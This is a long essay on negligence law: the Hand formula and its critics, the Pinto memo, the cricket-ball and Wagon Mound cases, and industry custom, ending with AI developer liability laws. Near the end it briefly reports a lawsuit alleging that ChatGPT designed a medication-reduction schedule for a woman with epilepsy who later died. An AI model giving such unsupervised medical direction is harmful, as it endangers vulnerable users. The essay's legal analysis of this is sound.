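Posner's claim is partly historical, and Wright thinks it is false. Hand was a federal judge for about five decades, and by Wright's count he mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949. Wright argues that Hand did not use the test to decide negligence in any of them, including the barge case. Other judges rarely took it up. By July 2002, federal appeals courts had cited Carroll Towing 57 times. Twenty-five of those citations came from Posner's own court, all after he joined it, and he or his like-minded colleague Frank Easterbrook wrote almost all of them. State courts,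 which decide most negligence cases, had cited the case 49 times in 55 years.

A count of citations misses courts that weigh the same factors without mentioning the barge case. Perry lists well over a dozen such decisions, from California to Maine, and similar tests in Australia, Canada, England, Ireland and Israel. Gilles cites the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, who drafted part of the third Restatement and found no American jurisdiction whose cases clearly rejected balancing. Wright answers that judges often recite a balancing test at the start of an opinion and then decide the case on other grounds, a claim that a list of endorsements can't refute.

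Both sides agree that judges almost never give the formula to juries. It therefore seems well established that American judges use the formula to talk about negligence, but much less well established that it explains who wins. Experiments can test whether jurors weigh costs and risks this way without instructions.

Zipursky's preference for ordinary care over the formula does not depend on counting cases. Keating replies that lawyers could hardly remove the formula from American negligence law now and should not want to, because it supplies the test of justified care that he thinks Zipursky's account lacks.

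Keating also suggests that the formula suits some cases better than others. It would have added nothing in the haystack case, where everyone could see what the right precaution was and the dispute was about whether the court could fairly expect it of a man like Menlove. The formula is more helpful when a business, such as a barge company, imposes the same risk repeatedly and has time to plan. It is then natural to ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what it would cost to avoid. This seems a sensible way to limit Posner's claim while keeping the formula, although the barge case itself depended partly on one man's long, unexcused absence.

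### Weighing unlike things

Even when a court has all the facts, it can't apply the formula without a value judgment. Gilles gives the example of a surgeon who could have ordered $1,000 tests that would have avoided a 1 percent chance of his patient losing the use of her left leg. Those facts supply B, P and L, but to decide whether he should have ordered the tests, someone still has to judge whether avoiding that risk was worth $1,000.

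Posner would value burdens and risks by what people would pay, but Gilles identifies at least four other approaches. Welfare economists would compare effects on well-being. Keating looks for terms that free and equal people could accept as fair, balancing everyone's liberty against everyone's security. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also used willingness to pay, but to promote equal resources. A fifth approach, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, replaces the algebra with a prudent person's sense of which course is the lesser evil. So a court that weighs burdens against risks has not necessarily adopted Posner's view of how to value them.

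Hand did not share that view. In Conway v. O'Brien (1940), an opinion that Keating quotes, he wrote that the decision always involves a "choice between incommensurables", and that the law gives it to a jury because jurors are likely to follow accepted standards. Nine years later he added that attempts to put figures on the factors were illusory. The difficulty was not apparent in the barge case because it involved only property damage and was an admiralty case, which judges decide without a jury.

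If the interests have no common measure, there may be no single best level of care, and a jury could reasonably accept either part-time or full-time attendance. Replacing money with a better measure of value would still leave a duty to maximize, since the best option by that measure would be compulsory. In a 1936 obscenity case that Gilles discusses, Hand described the task as finding "a passable compromise between opposing interests" and compared the jury's verdict to the standard of care. That sounds closer to satisficing than to Posner's view. But Hand made the remark in a case about something else, and he never explained how it fits with an inequality that gives a definite answer once the numbers are known.

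Simons (2007) uses examples to test the method of adding up costs and benefits. In one, which he takes from Keating, falling equipment has crushed a technician during a World Cup broadcast. Saving his life would cut off a billion viewers for half an hour. If a small disappointment counts for something, a billion of them could outweigh his life, but hardly anybody would let him die. In another, Louise drives a full bus on Monday and the same bus with one passenger on Tuesday. The expected harm from a crash is much lower on Tuesday, yet it seems wrong that she may therefore drive faster. Posner has acknowledged that his theory implies that people may drive faster through poor neighborhoods, because accidents there cost less.

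Other examples, by contrast, suggest that convenience to many people can sometimes justify a serious risk to a few. A much lower speed limit on fast roads would predictably save lives, and its main drawback would be slower journeys, but most people don't think it is obligatory. A tiny car that fits into small parking spaces is more dangerous for the people in it than a larger one, but selling it seems acceptable.

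Simons therefore rejects the simple versions of both views and endorses qualified ones. A qualified consequentialist would consider how the risks are distributed as well as their total size. A qualified deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, might add up benefits and burdens within one person's life but not across different people, or might look at the risk to each individual regardless of how many people face it. Simons thinks Hand's test is flexible enough for either view. This flexibility makes the test easier to defend but less informative, since much of the disagreement is now about what to count as B and L.

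Atiq's *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* turns one of these ideas into a procedure. Atiq first compares the heaviest burden the precaution would put on any one person with the largest expected loss any one person would suffer without it. If the two are roughly equal, Atiq compares the next pair of people, and uses totals only if no pair differs by much. Suppose a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10 percent chance of $10,000 of damage to one resident's property. The precaution costs a dollar more than the expected loss of $1,000, so the usual formula doesn't require it. But if 100 shareholders split the cost, each pays only $10.01, so Atiq would require the precaution to spare the resident the much larger expected loss.

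In his Jotwell review, *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, Simons worries about unusually vulnerable people. If a few passengers had a rare disorder that made sudden braking fatal, the largest individual loss would be enormous, and carmakers might have to redesign every car. He also points out that many small improvements, each costing buyers a few cents, could together make a complicated product unaffordable. Atiq replies that the procedure can tolerate larger differences between individuals when the total cost of removing them is high. This helps with the first worry but brings back much of the adding up that the procedure was supposed to limit.

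Most of these critics want more protection for potential victims than the optimum provides, but Zipursky objects that the formula can require too much. Rejecting Posner therefore does not by itself lead to a duty of good-enough care, because the alternative could just as well be a duty stricter than the optimum.

### The Pinto memorandum

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the Ford Motor Company. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) printed a table from an internal Ford memorandum about fuel leaks. A change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At the memorandum's values of $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, these losses total about $49.5 million. Making the change to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks would cost $137.5 million. B is nearly three times PL,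 so the formula would not require the change.

The Pinto was a small Ford whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford waited eight years to make the car safer because its cost-benefit analysis showed that earlier changes would not be profitable. For many people, the story became the standard example of what is wrong with putting a price on life.

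Schwartz examined the story in a 1991 article, and Simons summarizes his corrections. The figures dated from 1973, and Ford did not rely on them when it decided against a stronger tank. They covered all cars sold in the United States in a typical year, not just Pintos. The study was about rollovers, not rear-end collisions, as the heading of the table in Mother Jones indicates. A federal agency had supplied the controversial value of a life. The trade publication WardsAuto, also citing Schwartz, adds that Ford wrote the memorandum for regulators and that it did not address the company's liability to accident victims.

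The memorandum is therefore poor evidence of how Ford made its decision about the Pinto, but it still shows how much the formula depends on its inputs. With the other figures unchanged, the change becomes worthwhile once a life is valued at more than about $690,000. Atiq tries a value of $1 million, on the grounds that the people with most to lose would have lost more than the average, and concludes that the precaution is justified when one compares individuals. It would also be justified on the ordinary totals, since 180 deaths at $1 million each exceed $137.5 million, so the result in this example comes from the higher value of life, and comparing individuals adds little.

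Atiq also cites a famous verdict against Ford to support the new procedure. Lilly Gray died after another car struck her Pinto from behind, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered burns over most of his body. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to $3.5 million. Atiq suggests that the jurors objected to the way Ford added up costs and benefits. But if Schwartz is right that Ford did not base its decision on those figures, the verdict is weak evidence for any particular way of adding up costs and benefits.

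A defendant who did what Hand's formula requires may be unwise to say so in court. Simons (2007) reports Schwartz's observation that defense lawyers avoid arguing that a precaution was not worth its cost, because the argument may provoke a jury into awarding punitive damages. Gilles similarly thinks that a claimant's lawyer should welcome a jury instruction based on the formula, because it makes the defendant look like a penny-pincher.

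The popular story also leaves out that the $11 was the cost of strengthening the fuel tank in a car whose design Ford had already settled. Simons notes that if Ford was negligent to put the tank in such a vulnerable place, it should pay for the resulting injuries even if strengthening the tank afterwards would have cost too much.

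## The cricket ball case and risks small enough to ignore

Hand's formula always compares a risk with the cost of removing it. Lord Reid left the cost out in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a stray cricket ball decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In his view, a careful person may ignore a small enough risk, but the expense of preventing a substantial risk is no excuse for failing to prevent it.

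### Six balls in about thirty years

In August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester, when a ball from the nearby cricket ground hit her. The batsman had driven it over a fence about 78 yards away, and it traveled just under 100 yards in all. The fence was 7 feet high, but the ground sloped upward, so the top of the fence was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two men who had belonged to the club for over 30 years agreed that the hit was altogether exceptional. Stone sued the club's committee and members for failing to keep balls in.

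The club could hardly deny knowing that balls might come over, since about six had reached the road in some thirty years (Lord Porter, another of the five judges, put the period at 38 years). The trial judge found for the club, the Court of Appeal for Stone, and the House of Lords for the club. According to the entry *Bolton v Stone (1951)* in The New Oxford Companion to Law, the club seems to have let Stone keep the damages anyway.

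The judges reached this result for different reasons. Lord Porter accepted the trial judge's finding that a reasonable man would not have expected anyone to get hurt. Lord Oaksey relied on ordinary practice, since clubs and the pedestrians who walk past them habitually treat such risks as negligible. Lord Reid thought that the injury was foreseeable, but that foreseeability was not enough, because in crowded modern conditions even the most careful person creates some risks. He said that a careful man tries not "to create a risk which is substantial".

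To decide whether a risk is substantial, Lord Reid would consider how likely an injury is and how serious it would be, but not how difficult it is to prevent. This club passed his test, but a club that could not play on its ground without creating a substantial risk should not, in his view, play there at all. He thought the case was close to the borderline, and would have decided against the club if the risk had been anything more than extremely small. It is somewhat unclear where he would draw the line, because many risks are neither extremely small nor, in ordinary speech, substantial.

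### A small risk that cost nothing to remove

Lord Reid returned to small risks in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, a 1966 decision of the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia. The case is known as The Wagon Mound (No 2) and usually cited from the 1967 report. The ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because of an open valve. Sparks from welding set fire to cotton debris in the oil, and the fire destroyed boats and a wharf. A fire had been unlikely, but Lord Reid held that a reasonable man would neglect even a small risk only if he had "some valid reason for doing so", such as the considerable expense of removing it. There was no such reason here. A vigilant engineer would have noticed the leak early, and preventing the harm would have cost nothing, according to a student case summary, *The Wagon Mound No.2*.

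According to Jaeger, there were three kinds of risk in law after this decision. People may ignore far-fetched risks but must not impose substantial ones. They may run risks that are real but small only if they have a reason not to remove them.

The middle category fixes a serious fault in the earlier test. Under the *Bolton* test alone, an engineer who saw the oil escaping would have been allowed to leave the valve open out of laziness if a fire was unlikely enough. Bradley's objection to satisficing applies here too, and the solution is again to take the burden of prevention into account.

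English courts have considered the cost of precautions much more widely than Lord Reid's two judgments suggest. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that the House of Lords weighed costs against risks at least six times between the two cases, and that Lord Reid did so each time. In a 1956 case about an injured employee, for example, he said that employers must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an accident against the difficulty and expense of the precaution. None of the six decisions restricted this weighing to small risks. Gilles agrees that Lord Reid still wanted to exclude cost when a risk was substantial, but found no later English judge who had relied on The Wagon Mound (No 2) for that rule.

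The High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) shows how the reading of *Bolton* has changed. Phoebe Lewis was walking through Battersea Park in London when a cricket ball hit her in the eye. A straight drive would travel about 50 metres from the batsman to the path, and there was no fence in between. The trial judge awarded her nearly £17,000 because the council had put up no warning. Mr Justice Stewart reversed the decision on appeal. He read *Bolton* as requiring a court to consider the chance of an accident, its potential seriousness and "the measures which could be taken" against it, although Lord Reid had tried to exclude the difficulty of those measures from the test.

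A sign would have been cheap, so the case depended on whether it would have done any good. The judge thought not, since anyone on the path could see grown men playing cricket and assume they were using a hard ball. He also thought an accident unlikely. The park had at least 10 million visits a year, and a parks officer who had worked for the council since 1989 knew of no similar injury. The judge contrasted this with a 1977 case in which a club had repeatedly hit balls into neighboring gardens. There, Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane considered the club negligent every time a ball came over the fence and did damage.

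### Why the cost might not matter

Lord Reid's original test may have lost in the courts, but it has philosophical defenders. The best known are Wright and the Canadian legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, who base it on Immanuel Kant's idea of equal freedom. As Jaeger explains, Kant thought that everyone has an innate right to be free from constraint by other people's choices, as far as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. A person who endangers others for his own gain, without their consent, treats them as a means to his ends. But nobody can drive, build or play cricket without creating some risk, so a ban on all risk would destroy freedom of action. The Kantians therefore distinguish significant risks from the insignificant ones that come with living among other people. Someone who imposes a significant risk on people who have not accepted it wrongs them, however much he saves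 by doing so.

On the economic view, by contrast, it does not matter who saves and who suffers. In Jaeger's example, the Hand formula does not require someone to spend $500 to spare another person an expected loss of $499. A Kantian would reply that the injurer keeps the $500, which does nothing for the person in danger. Weinrib, quoted by Simons, says that someone who refuses to reduce the risk of his activity treats the world as "the dumping ground for one's harmful effects". Weinrib even suspects that the concession to cost in The Wagon Mound (No 2) was a mistake.

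Taken strictly, this account would seem to condemn much ordinary driving. In *The refreshing SCC*, a message to an online discussion group for lawyers, Wright (2008) reads the two English cases as making a significant risk negligent however burdensome it would be to avoid, but he adds an exception for risks justified by direct or indirect benefits to the people who bear them. In his article on the Hand formula, Wright finds a fuller version in the first Restatement. The risk must not be too serious, it must be necessary for some benefit that those at risk or everyone in society wants, and the benefit must significantly outweigh it. People must also have reduced the risk as far as they can without seriously impairing the benefit.

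Wright's exception makes the view more plausible and preserves what matters most to a Kantian, that nobody may endanger others purely for private profit. But the size of the risk is no longer all that matters. A court must also ask how much of the benefit a safer method would sacrifice, which is part of what Hand meant by the burden of a precaution.

Some older cases seem to treat money as irrelevant. In a Scottish case from 1889 that Gilles describes, crusts of material fell inside a furnace and sent flames over two steelworkers, killing one of them. The only effective remedy was to shut the furnace down and clear it, which cost about £700, while the damages for the two men came to £150. The court held that the company should have shut the furnace down because the danger was considerable, though it did not directly discuss the expense. Jaeger also cites a study by Schwartz of nineteenth-century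 decisions in New Hampshire and California, which found no case where monetary cost alone excused a missing precaution. This fits the Kantian account, but one would also expect it if injured people mostly sued over cheap precautions.

### How large is significant?

The usual objection to the Kantian test is that nobody has said what makes a risk significant. Hand's formula compares two quantities, so it has a natural cutoff. The Kantian test considers only one, which can range from nothing to near certainty, so it needs a separate threshold. According to Jaeger, no Kantian scholar has yet tried to put a number on that threshold.

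It isn't even settled what the scale measures. Jaeger distinguishes a broad reading, on which significance depends on both probability and severity, from a narrow one, on which it depends mainly on probability, as long as the possible harm is not trivial. The probability also depends on the period considered. In *Bolton*, Lord Radcliffe called the chance of an accident "at any particular time" very remote. Suppose one in a hundred balls reaching the road would hit somebody. With six balls reaching it in thirty years, the chance of an injury is about 1 in 500 in any one year. Over the 37 years between the building of the road and Stone's accident, it is about 7 percent. A court could call the first figure negligible and hesitate over the second, though both assume the same rate of injury.

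Weinrib replies that courts decide whether a risk is acceptable by casuistry, judging its magnitude case by case. This fairly describes what judges do, and the Hand formula is little better in practice, because litigants can rarely put figures on its terms either. In the same online discussion, the tort scholar Robert Stevens proposed something closer to a sliding threshold. He calls Hand's test "nonsense", but he accepts that the severity of the injury and the cost of avoiding it affect how likely the injury must be before there is a breach. His approach is easier to apply to the harbor fire, where the damage was grave and prevention was free, but he again gives up the claim that cost is irrelevant.

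Lord Oaksey's remark about clubs and pedestrians suggests instead that a risk is insignificant if both the people who create it and the people exposed to it routinely disregard it. Such a threshold really would be socially fixed, and people could find out where it was. But it has the weakness that Keating saw in ordinary care, because people can get used to risks they would reject if they thought about them. The replies therefore help a judge deciding a case more than they help a club that wants to know whether it needs a higher fence.

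### "Reasonably practicable" precautions

British safety law takes a middle course between Hand and Lord Reid. From the late nineteenth century, Parliament imposed detailed safety duties on employers, often qualifying them with the words "so far as reasonably practicable". Where a statute says only "practicable", the employer must do whatever is physically feasible, however expensive. Adding "reasonably" makes cost relevant, and the courts had to decide how much it should count.

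The standard answer comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. In a passage that Gilles quotes, Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. This test favors safety because a precaution can be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the risk, and because the burden of proof moves from the claimant to the defendant.

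Asquith did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and judges can disagree before they reach that question. In a 1938 case under the same mining statute, an engineer took the guard off a machine to repair it, and another worker put his hand in the moving parts while the engineer was testing it. Lord Atkin thought fencing off the area would have been disproportionate trouble for a danger lasting only a few minutes. The trial judge had thought a couple of trestles or planks would have been enough. The two judges apparently differed over how much effort the precaution would take and how much danger there was, so a more exact ratio would not have settled their disagreement.

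Gilles concludes that a relaxed version of this test also describes English negligence law better than either of its rivals. Under that version, people must take precautions against foreseeable risks unless the burden plainly outweighs the risk. He adds that judges weigh burden and risk in words and by impression, so the choice between Hand's test and Asquith's may not change many results.

### Numbers for tolerable risk

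Regulators have been more willing than judges or philosophers to put figures on acceptable risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, did so in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). As a guideline, it suggests that workers should ordinarily have to tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public on whom someone else imposes a risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The HSE regards a risk of about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

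Above the upper limit, the HSE treats an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between the limits, people may carry on the activity if they have reduced the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below 1 in a million, the HSE does not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

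The scheme has much the same structure as The Wagon Mound (No 2). Risks above a ceiling are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them, and cost matters only below it. But the ceiling is far higher than most people would expect from the word "significant". A business that exposed each of its neighbors to a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of death would be below it, and could continue if reducing the risk cost too much. The figures are guidelines for regulating hazardous activities, so a defendant in a negligence case cannot rely on them as a safe harbor.

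### One net, three tests

Suppose a cricket club could put up a net that would stop every ball, and an injury would cost the victim £100,000. At a ground beside a quiet lane, the chance of an injury is 1 in 500 a year, the same as the estimate for *Bolton*, so the expected loss is £200 a year. At a ground beside a busy street, just as many balls escape, but one in ten hits someone. The chance of an injury there is 1 in 50 a year, and the expected loss is £2,000 a year. Suppose also that a risk is substantial if the annual chance of an injury is above 1 in 100, and that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the expected loss. Both cutoffs are invented, since the law sets neither.

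| Road | Yearly cost of net | Expected loss | Hand formula | Substantial risk | Gross disproportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane | £100 | £200 | Required | Not required | Required |
| Quiet lane | £400 | £200 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Quiet lane | £1,000 | £200 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Busy street | £1,000 | £2,000 | Required | Required | Required |
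| Busy street | £4,000 | £2,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Busy street | £10,000 | £2,000 | Not required | Required | Not required |

Under the substantial-risk test, the answer depends on the road, whatever the net costs. The test is more lenient than Hand's formula beside the lane, where the club may do without a £100 net that would save £200. It is stricter beside the street, where a club that can't afford a £10,000 net has to stop playing. The Wagon Mound (No 2) would probably change the first row, since £100 is hardly a considerable expense.

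The gross disproportion test is B < kPL again, with k at 3 instead of the one third in the barge example. It requires every precaution that Hand's formula requires, and some that cost more than they save. An economist would say that spending £4,000 on the net wastes £2,000. A defender of the test could say that physical safety matters more than an equal sum of money. Either way, the duty is not a maximizing one in Posner's sense, and it requires more care than the optimum. Only the substantial-risk test lets the club take less care than the optimum.

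All three columns give the chance that somebody gets hurt, but the HSE's limits apply to the risk to each individual, and the two measures can rank the same places in opposite orders. Suppose that 20 people use the lane equally, 2,000 use the street equally, and one injury in a hundred is fatal. Each person in the lane then has a 1 in a million chance of being killed by a ball in a given year, which is the HSE's lower limit, and each person in the street has a 1 in 10 million chance. The street fails the substantial-risk test even though everyone who walks there is safer than the people in the lane. This is especially awkward for the Kantians, because if the wrong consists in what the club does to each person it endangers, it is hard to see why the presence of other pedestrians should make that wrong worse.

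## The tugboat radio case and the authority of industry custom

Lord Oaksey excused the cricket club because clubs and passers-by habitually treated stray balls as a negligible risk. If common practice were always an excuse, every trade could decide for itself how careful to be. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeal about two tugs that towed their barges into a storm, Learned Hand held that trades do not have that power.

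### Broken radios

In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were heading north along the American coast, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank after its crew had got off.

A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the breakwater, partly because the morning forecast predicted increasing winds. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the Montrose admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like it. Both tugs had radio receivers, but neither worked. The sets belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

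Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios. The others relied on their crews to have them, if they considered radios at all. In his opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, Hand conceded that reasonable prudence usually is common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". He reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care is required, and that some precautions are so important that nobody is excused for omitting them even if everyone does. The tugs had to bear half the loss of the barges, which were also at fault because their pumps had failed in weather the barges should have survived.

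This reasoning went further than the case required. Hand said there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. His formal holding was that the tugs were unseaworthy, a term of maritime law, though lawyers have long treated his remarks as a statement about negligence. He also moved rather quickly from the fact that some people thought a radio necessary to the conclusion that they were right, when they might have been overcautious.

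Hand's other reasons are better. A radio was cheap and protected the tow from a danger that its master could not learn about any other way, which is much the same comparison Hand later turned into a formula. The four masters who took shelter were also unusually good witnesses, because they had decided before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. But Hand wrote in 1932 that an adequate set "can now be got at small cost", and the tugs had sailed in 1928, so the relevant price and reliability were those of radios in 1928. Other tugs had working sets at the time, which suggests that the answer would have been the same.

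### What a custom is evidence of

In Trimarco v. Klein (1982), also in Open Casebook, New York's highest court explained why custom matters. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open his bathtub door, which was made of ordinary glass, when it shattered and cut him severely. Experts testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who installed shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. A jury set Trimarco's damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40 percent for his own carelessness.

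The court held that this evidence was enough to support a finding of negligence. A custom reflects the judgment and experience of many people. It also shows that a precaution is practical, and that the defendant had a chance to learn about it. A custom need not be universal, but the jury must still find it reasonable because, as the court put it, customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else".

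The agent had described what landlords did when they were already installing glass. He had not said that they replaced old doors that were still intact, so Trimarco's landlord may not have departed from the custom. The custom was still good evidence that safety glass was affordable and easy to get, and that landlords knew about it. The jury then had to decide whether a door that had once been acceptable no longer was. So a custom can count against a defendant who has arguably complied with it.

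A trade may be slow to adopt a precaution because the people who would pay for it are often not the people it would protect. Customers can correct this if they notice the danger and can go elsewhere. Trimarco and his wife could not notice it, since ordinary glass looked just like safety glass. The barge owner had a contract with the tugs and could have insisted on radios, so the towing trade's habits are somewhat better evidence of sensible practice than landlords' habits are. Treating custom as conclusive would also make trades slower to improve, because companies could limit their legal duties by all declining to adopt new precautions.

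Under Hand's rule, courts can therefore condemn a careless practice that everyone follows, which Keating worried they could not do under a standard of ordinary care. The rule also limits how far society fixes the standard. A trade's usual practice is often the best available guide to what is good enough, but a judge or jury can reject it and must then decide on some other basis.

### Written standards and statutes

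Trimarco had to go to trial again because the first jury had heard about a statute that did not apply to him. From July 1973, New York required safety glass in bathrooms, but only in new installations, and his door was older. Similarly, in the tug case, a federal statute required certain ships to carry a radio transmitter so they could call for help, but Hand thought it had no bearing on whether tugs needed receivers.

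When a statute does fit the case, violating it can establish breach without further argument about what a reasonable person would have done, which lawyers call negligence per se. The statute must be meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In Martin v. Herzog (1920), New York's highest court held that driving at night without the lights required by law was negligence in itself. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage.

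Courts excuse some violations. In Tedla v. Ellman (1939), the same court accepted that a person may break a safety rule when following it would be more dangerous. Courts also require a connection between the rule and the carelessness. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical license, and the court held that the missing license did not show that he had treated her badly. A similar argument may come up in California, where the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication. If a California court followed Brown, the parents would still have to show carelessness.

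Complying with a statute usually does not excuse a defendant, because the statute sets a minimum, but there are exceptions. Under a Michigan law that the state's supreme court applied in 2003, makers of federally approved drugs were not liable, with some exceptions. Texas law presumes that a carmaker who met federal safety standards is not liable, but lets the claimant show that a standard was inadequate. Federal law can also displace state negligence law. In 2000 the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment. In cases like these the law treats a fixed level of care as good enough, even if a jury would disagree.

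Most standards are less powerful. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined 107 reported American cases that discussed industry standards, including voluntary ones written by engineering bodies. They found that compliance is almost never conclusive, and that noncompliance alone rarely makes a defendant liable. Much of the dispute is about whether the jury should hear about a standard at all, since jurors may mistake an official-looking document for the law.

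Judges often ask whether a standard was addressed to someone in the defendant's position. For example, some courts refuse to use workplace safety regulations against manufacturers because the regulations apply to employers. Judges also consider when a standard was published. The Supreme Court of Mississippi held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. By that reasoning, the low price of a radio in 1932 would be some evidence of what was possible in 1928, but weak evidence of what a careful owner would have done.

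The survey is useful mainly as a catalog of how courts use standards. Its cases came from keyword searches and are not a representative sample. Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from an outline and case summaries, and that the lead author then revised the draft. Elsewhere, the article contains at least one error, a footnote that quotes Hand as valuing custom for its "collective and cumulative learning", a phrase that does not appear in his opinion.

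### Companies that develop AI

The phrase still describes well why custom deserves weight, and it suggests that the customs of AI developers do not yet deserve much. According to Hurwitz and Lu, formal standards have usually followed years of accidents and lawsuits, as they did with railroads and cars. With AI, governments and companies want the standards first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization should manage its AI systems. Both are mostly about process. A company that followed them could show it had a system for identifying risks, but a jury could still find that the system missed an obvious risk.

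*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes what ordinary negligence law would expect of AI developers. A reasonable developer would know the techniques in common use, and ignorance of them would be no excuse, even for an unpaid hobbyist. Complying with industry standards would not be enough if the whole industry lagged. But a developer would not have to adopt new research not yet well established in practice.

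It is hard to say what is well established. Choi sees some grounds for optimism, because a fairly small community builds commercial AI systems in fairly similar ways. But the national framework leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to measure many of the risks. Choi therefore suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by their actual customs, as they judge doctors and lawyers. Developers could then follow any recognized school of practice, but they would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

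This would give companies room to experiment, but it seems to defer to custom where custom is least reliable. When practices are new and nobody knows which of them work, the fact that several companies follow one is weak evidence that it is safe. Hurwitz and Lu also expect courts to be less deferential to AI engineers than to doctors, because AI engineers are not a licensed profession that can discipline its own members.

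One company's precautions can be used against competitors that don't take them. Suppose one developer tests its chatbot in long conversations with simulated teenagers, and its competitors don't. A claimant could compare the first developer to the one towing line that supplied radios, and argue that the others were "too slack". The competitors could reply, as the trial judge told the jury in Trimarco, that one landlord's better practice does not by itself establish a standard. The outcome should depend on how much the tests cost and how much harm they prevent, and the first developer's experience would be useful evidence of both. A company's own written policies can also be used against it if it departs from them, which unfortunately gives cautious companies a reason to write less down.

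### California's vetoed duty of care

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering developers of the most expensive AI models. In the wording Choi quotes, it would have required them to take reasonable care not to produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

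One argument for such a duty is that a flexible standard can keep up with changing technology better than a list of required tests. Choi also favors negligence because it focuses on the people who build AI systems, whereas much regulation depends on technical features such as the amount of computing power used in training. SB 1047 would also have let the state's attorney general go to court over an imminent threat to public safety. Ordinary negligence law lets people sue only after somebody is hurt, which is a serious drawback when the harm is a mass-casualty attack.

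Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Other critics doubt reasonable care itself. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems, thinks it could be an excellent way to govern AI, but worries that judges and jurors who are not experts define it only after an injury. By the time a case reaches trial, the technology may have changed so much that companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

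The tug owner could have made the same complaint about a 1932 decision on 1928 radios. The complaint is reasonable, but the veto did little to address it, because developers remain subject to ordinary negligence law. As Choi notes, courts can hear negligence claims without a new statute. California mainly lost the bill's early enforcement, along with its requirement that developers write and follow a safety plan.

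California recovered part of the second with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents. They face civil penalties if they do not follow the framework. New York enacted a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. SB 53 does not require the precautions in the framework to be reasonable, so each company largely sets its own threshold, which is close to what Menlove wanted. But the threshold is public, and a claimant can still argue in a negligence case that it was too low.

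A second California law, SB 243, is more specific. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. Violating a rule like this could count as negligence per se, as with the law on lights. The rule would probably not help people injured before it took effect, for much the same reason that the glass statute did not help Trimarco.

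### The chatbot suits

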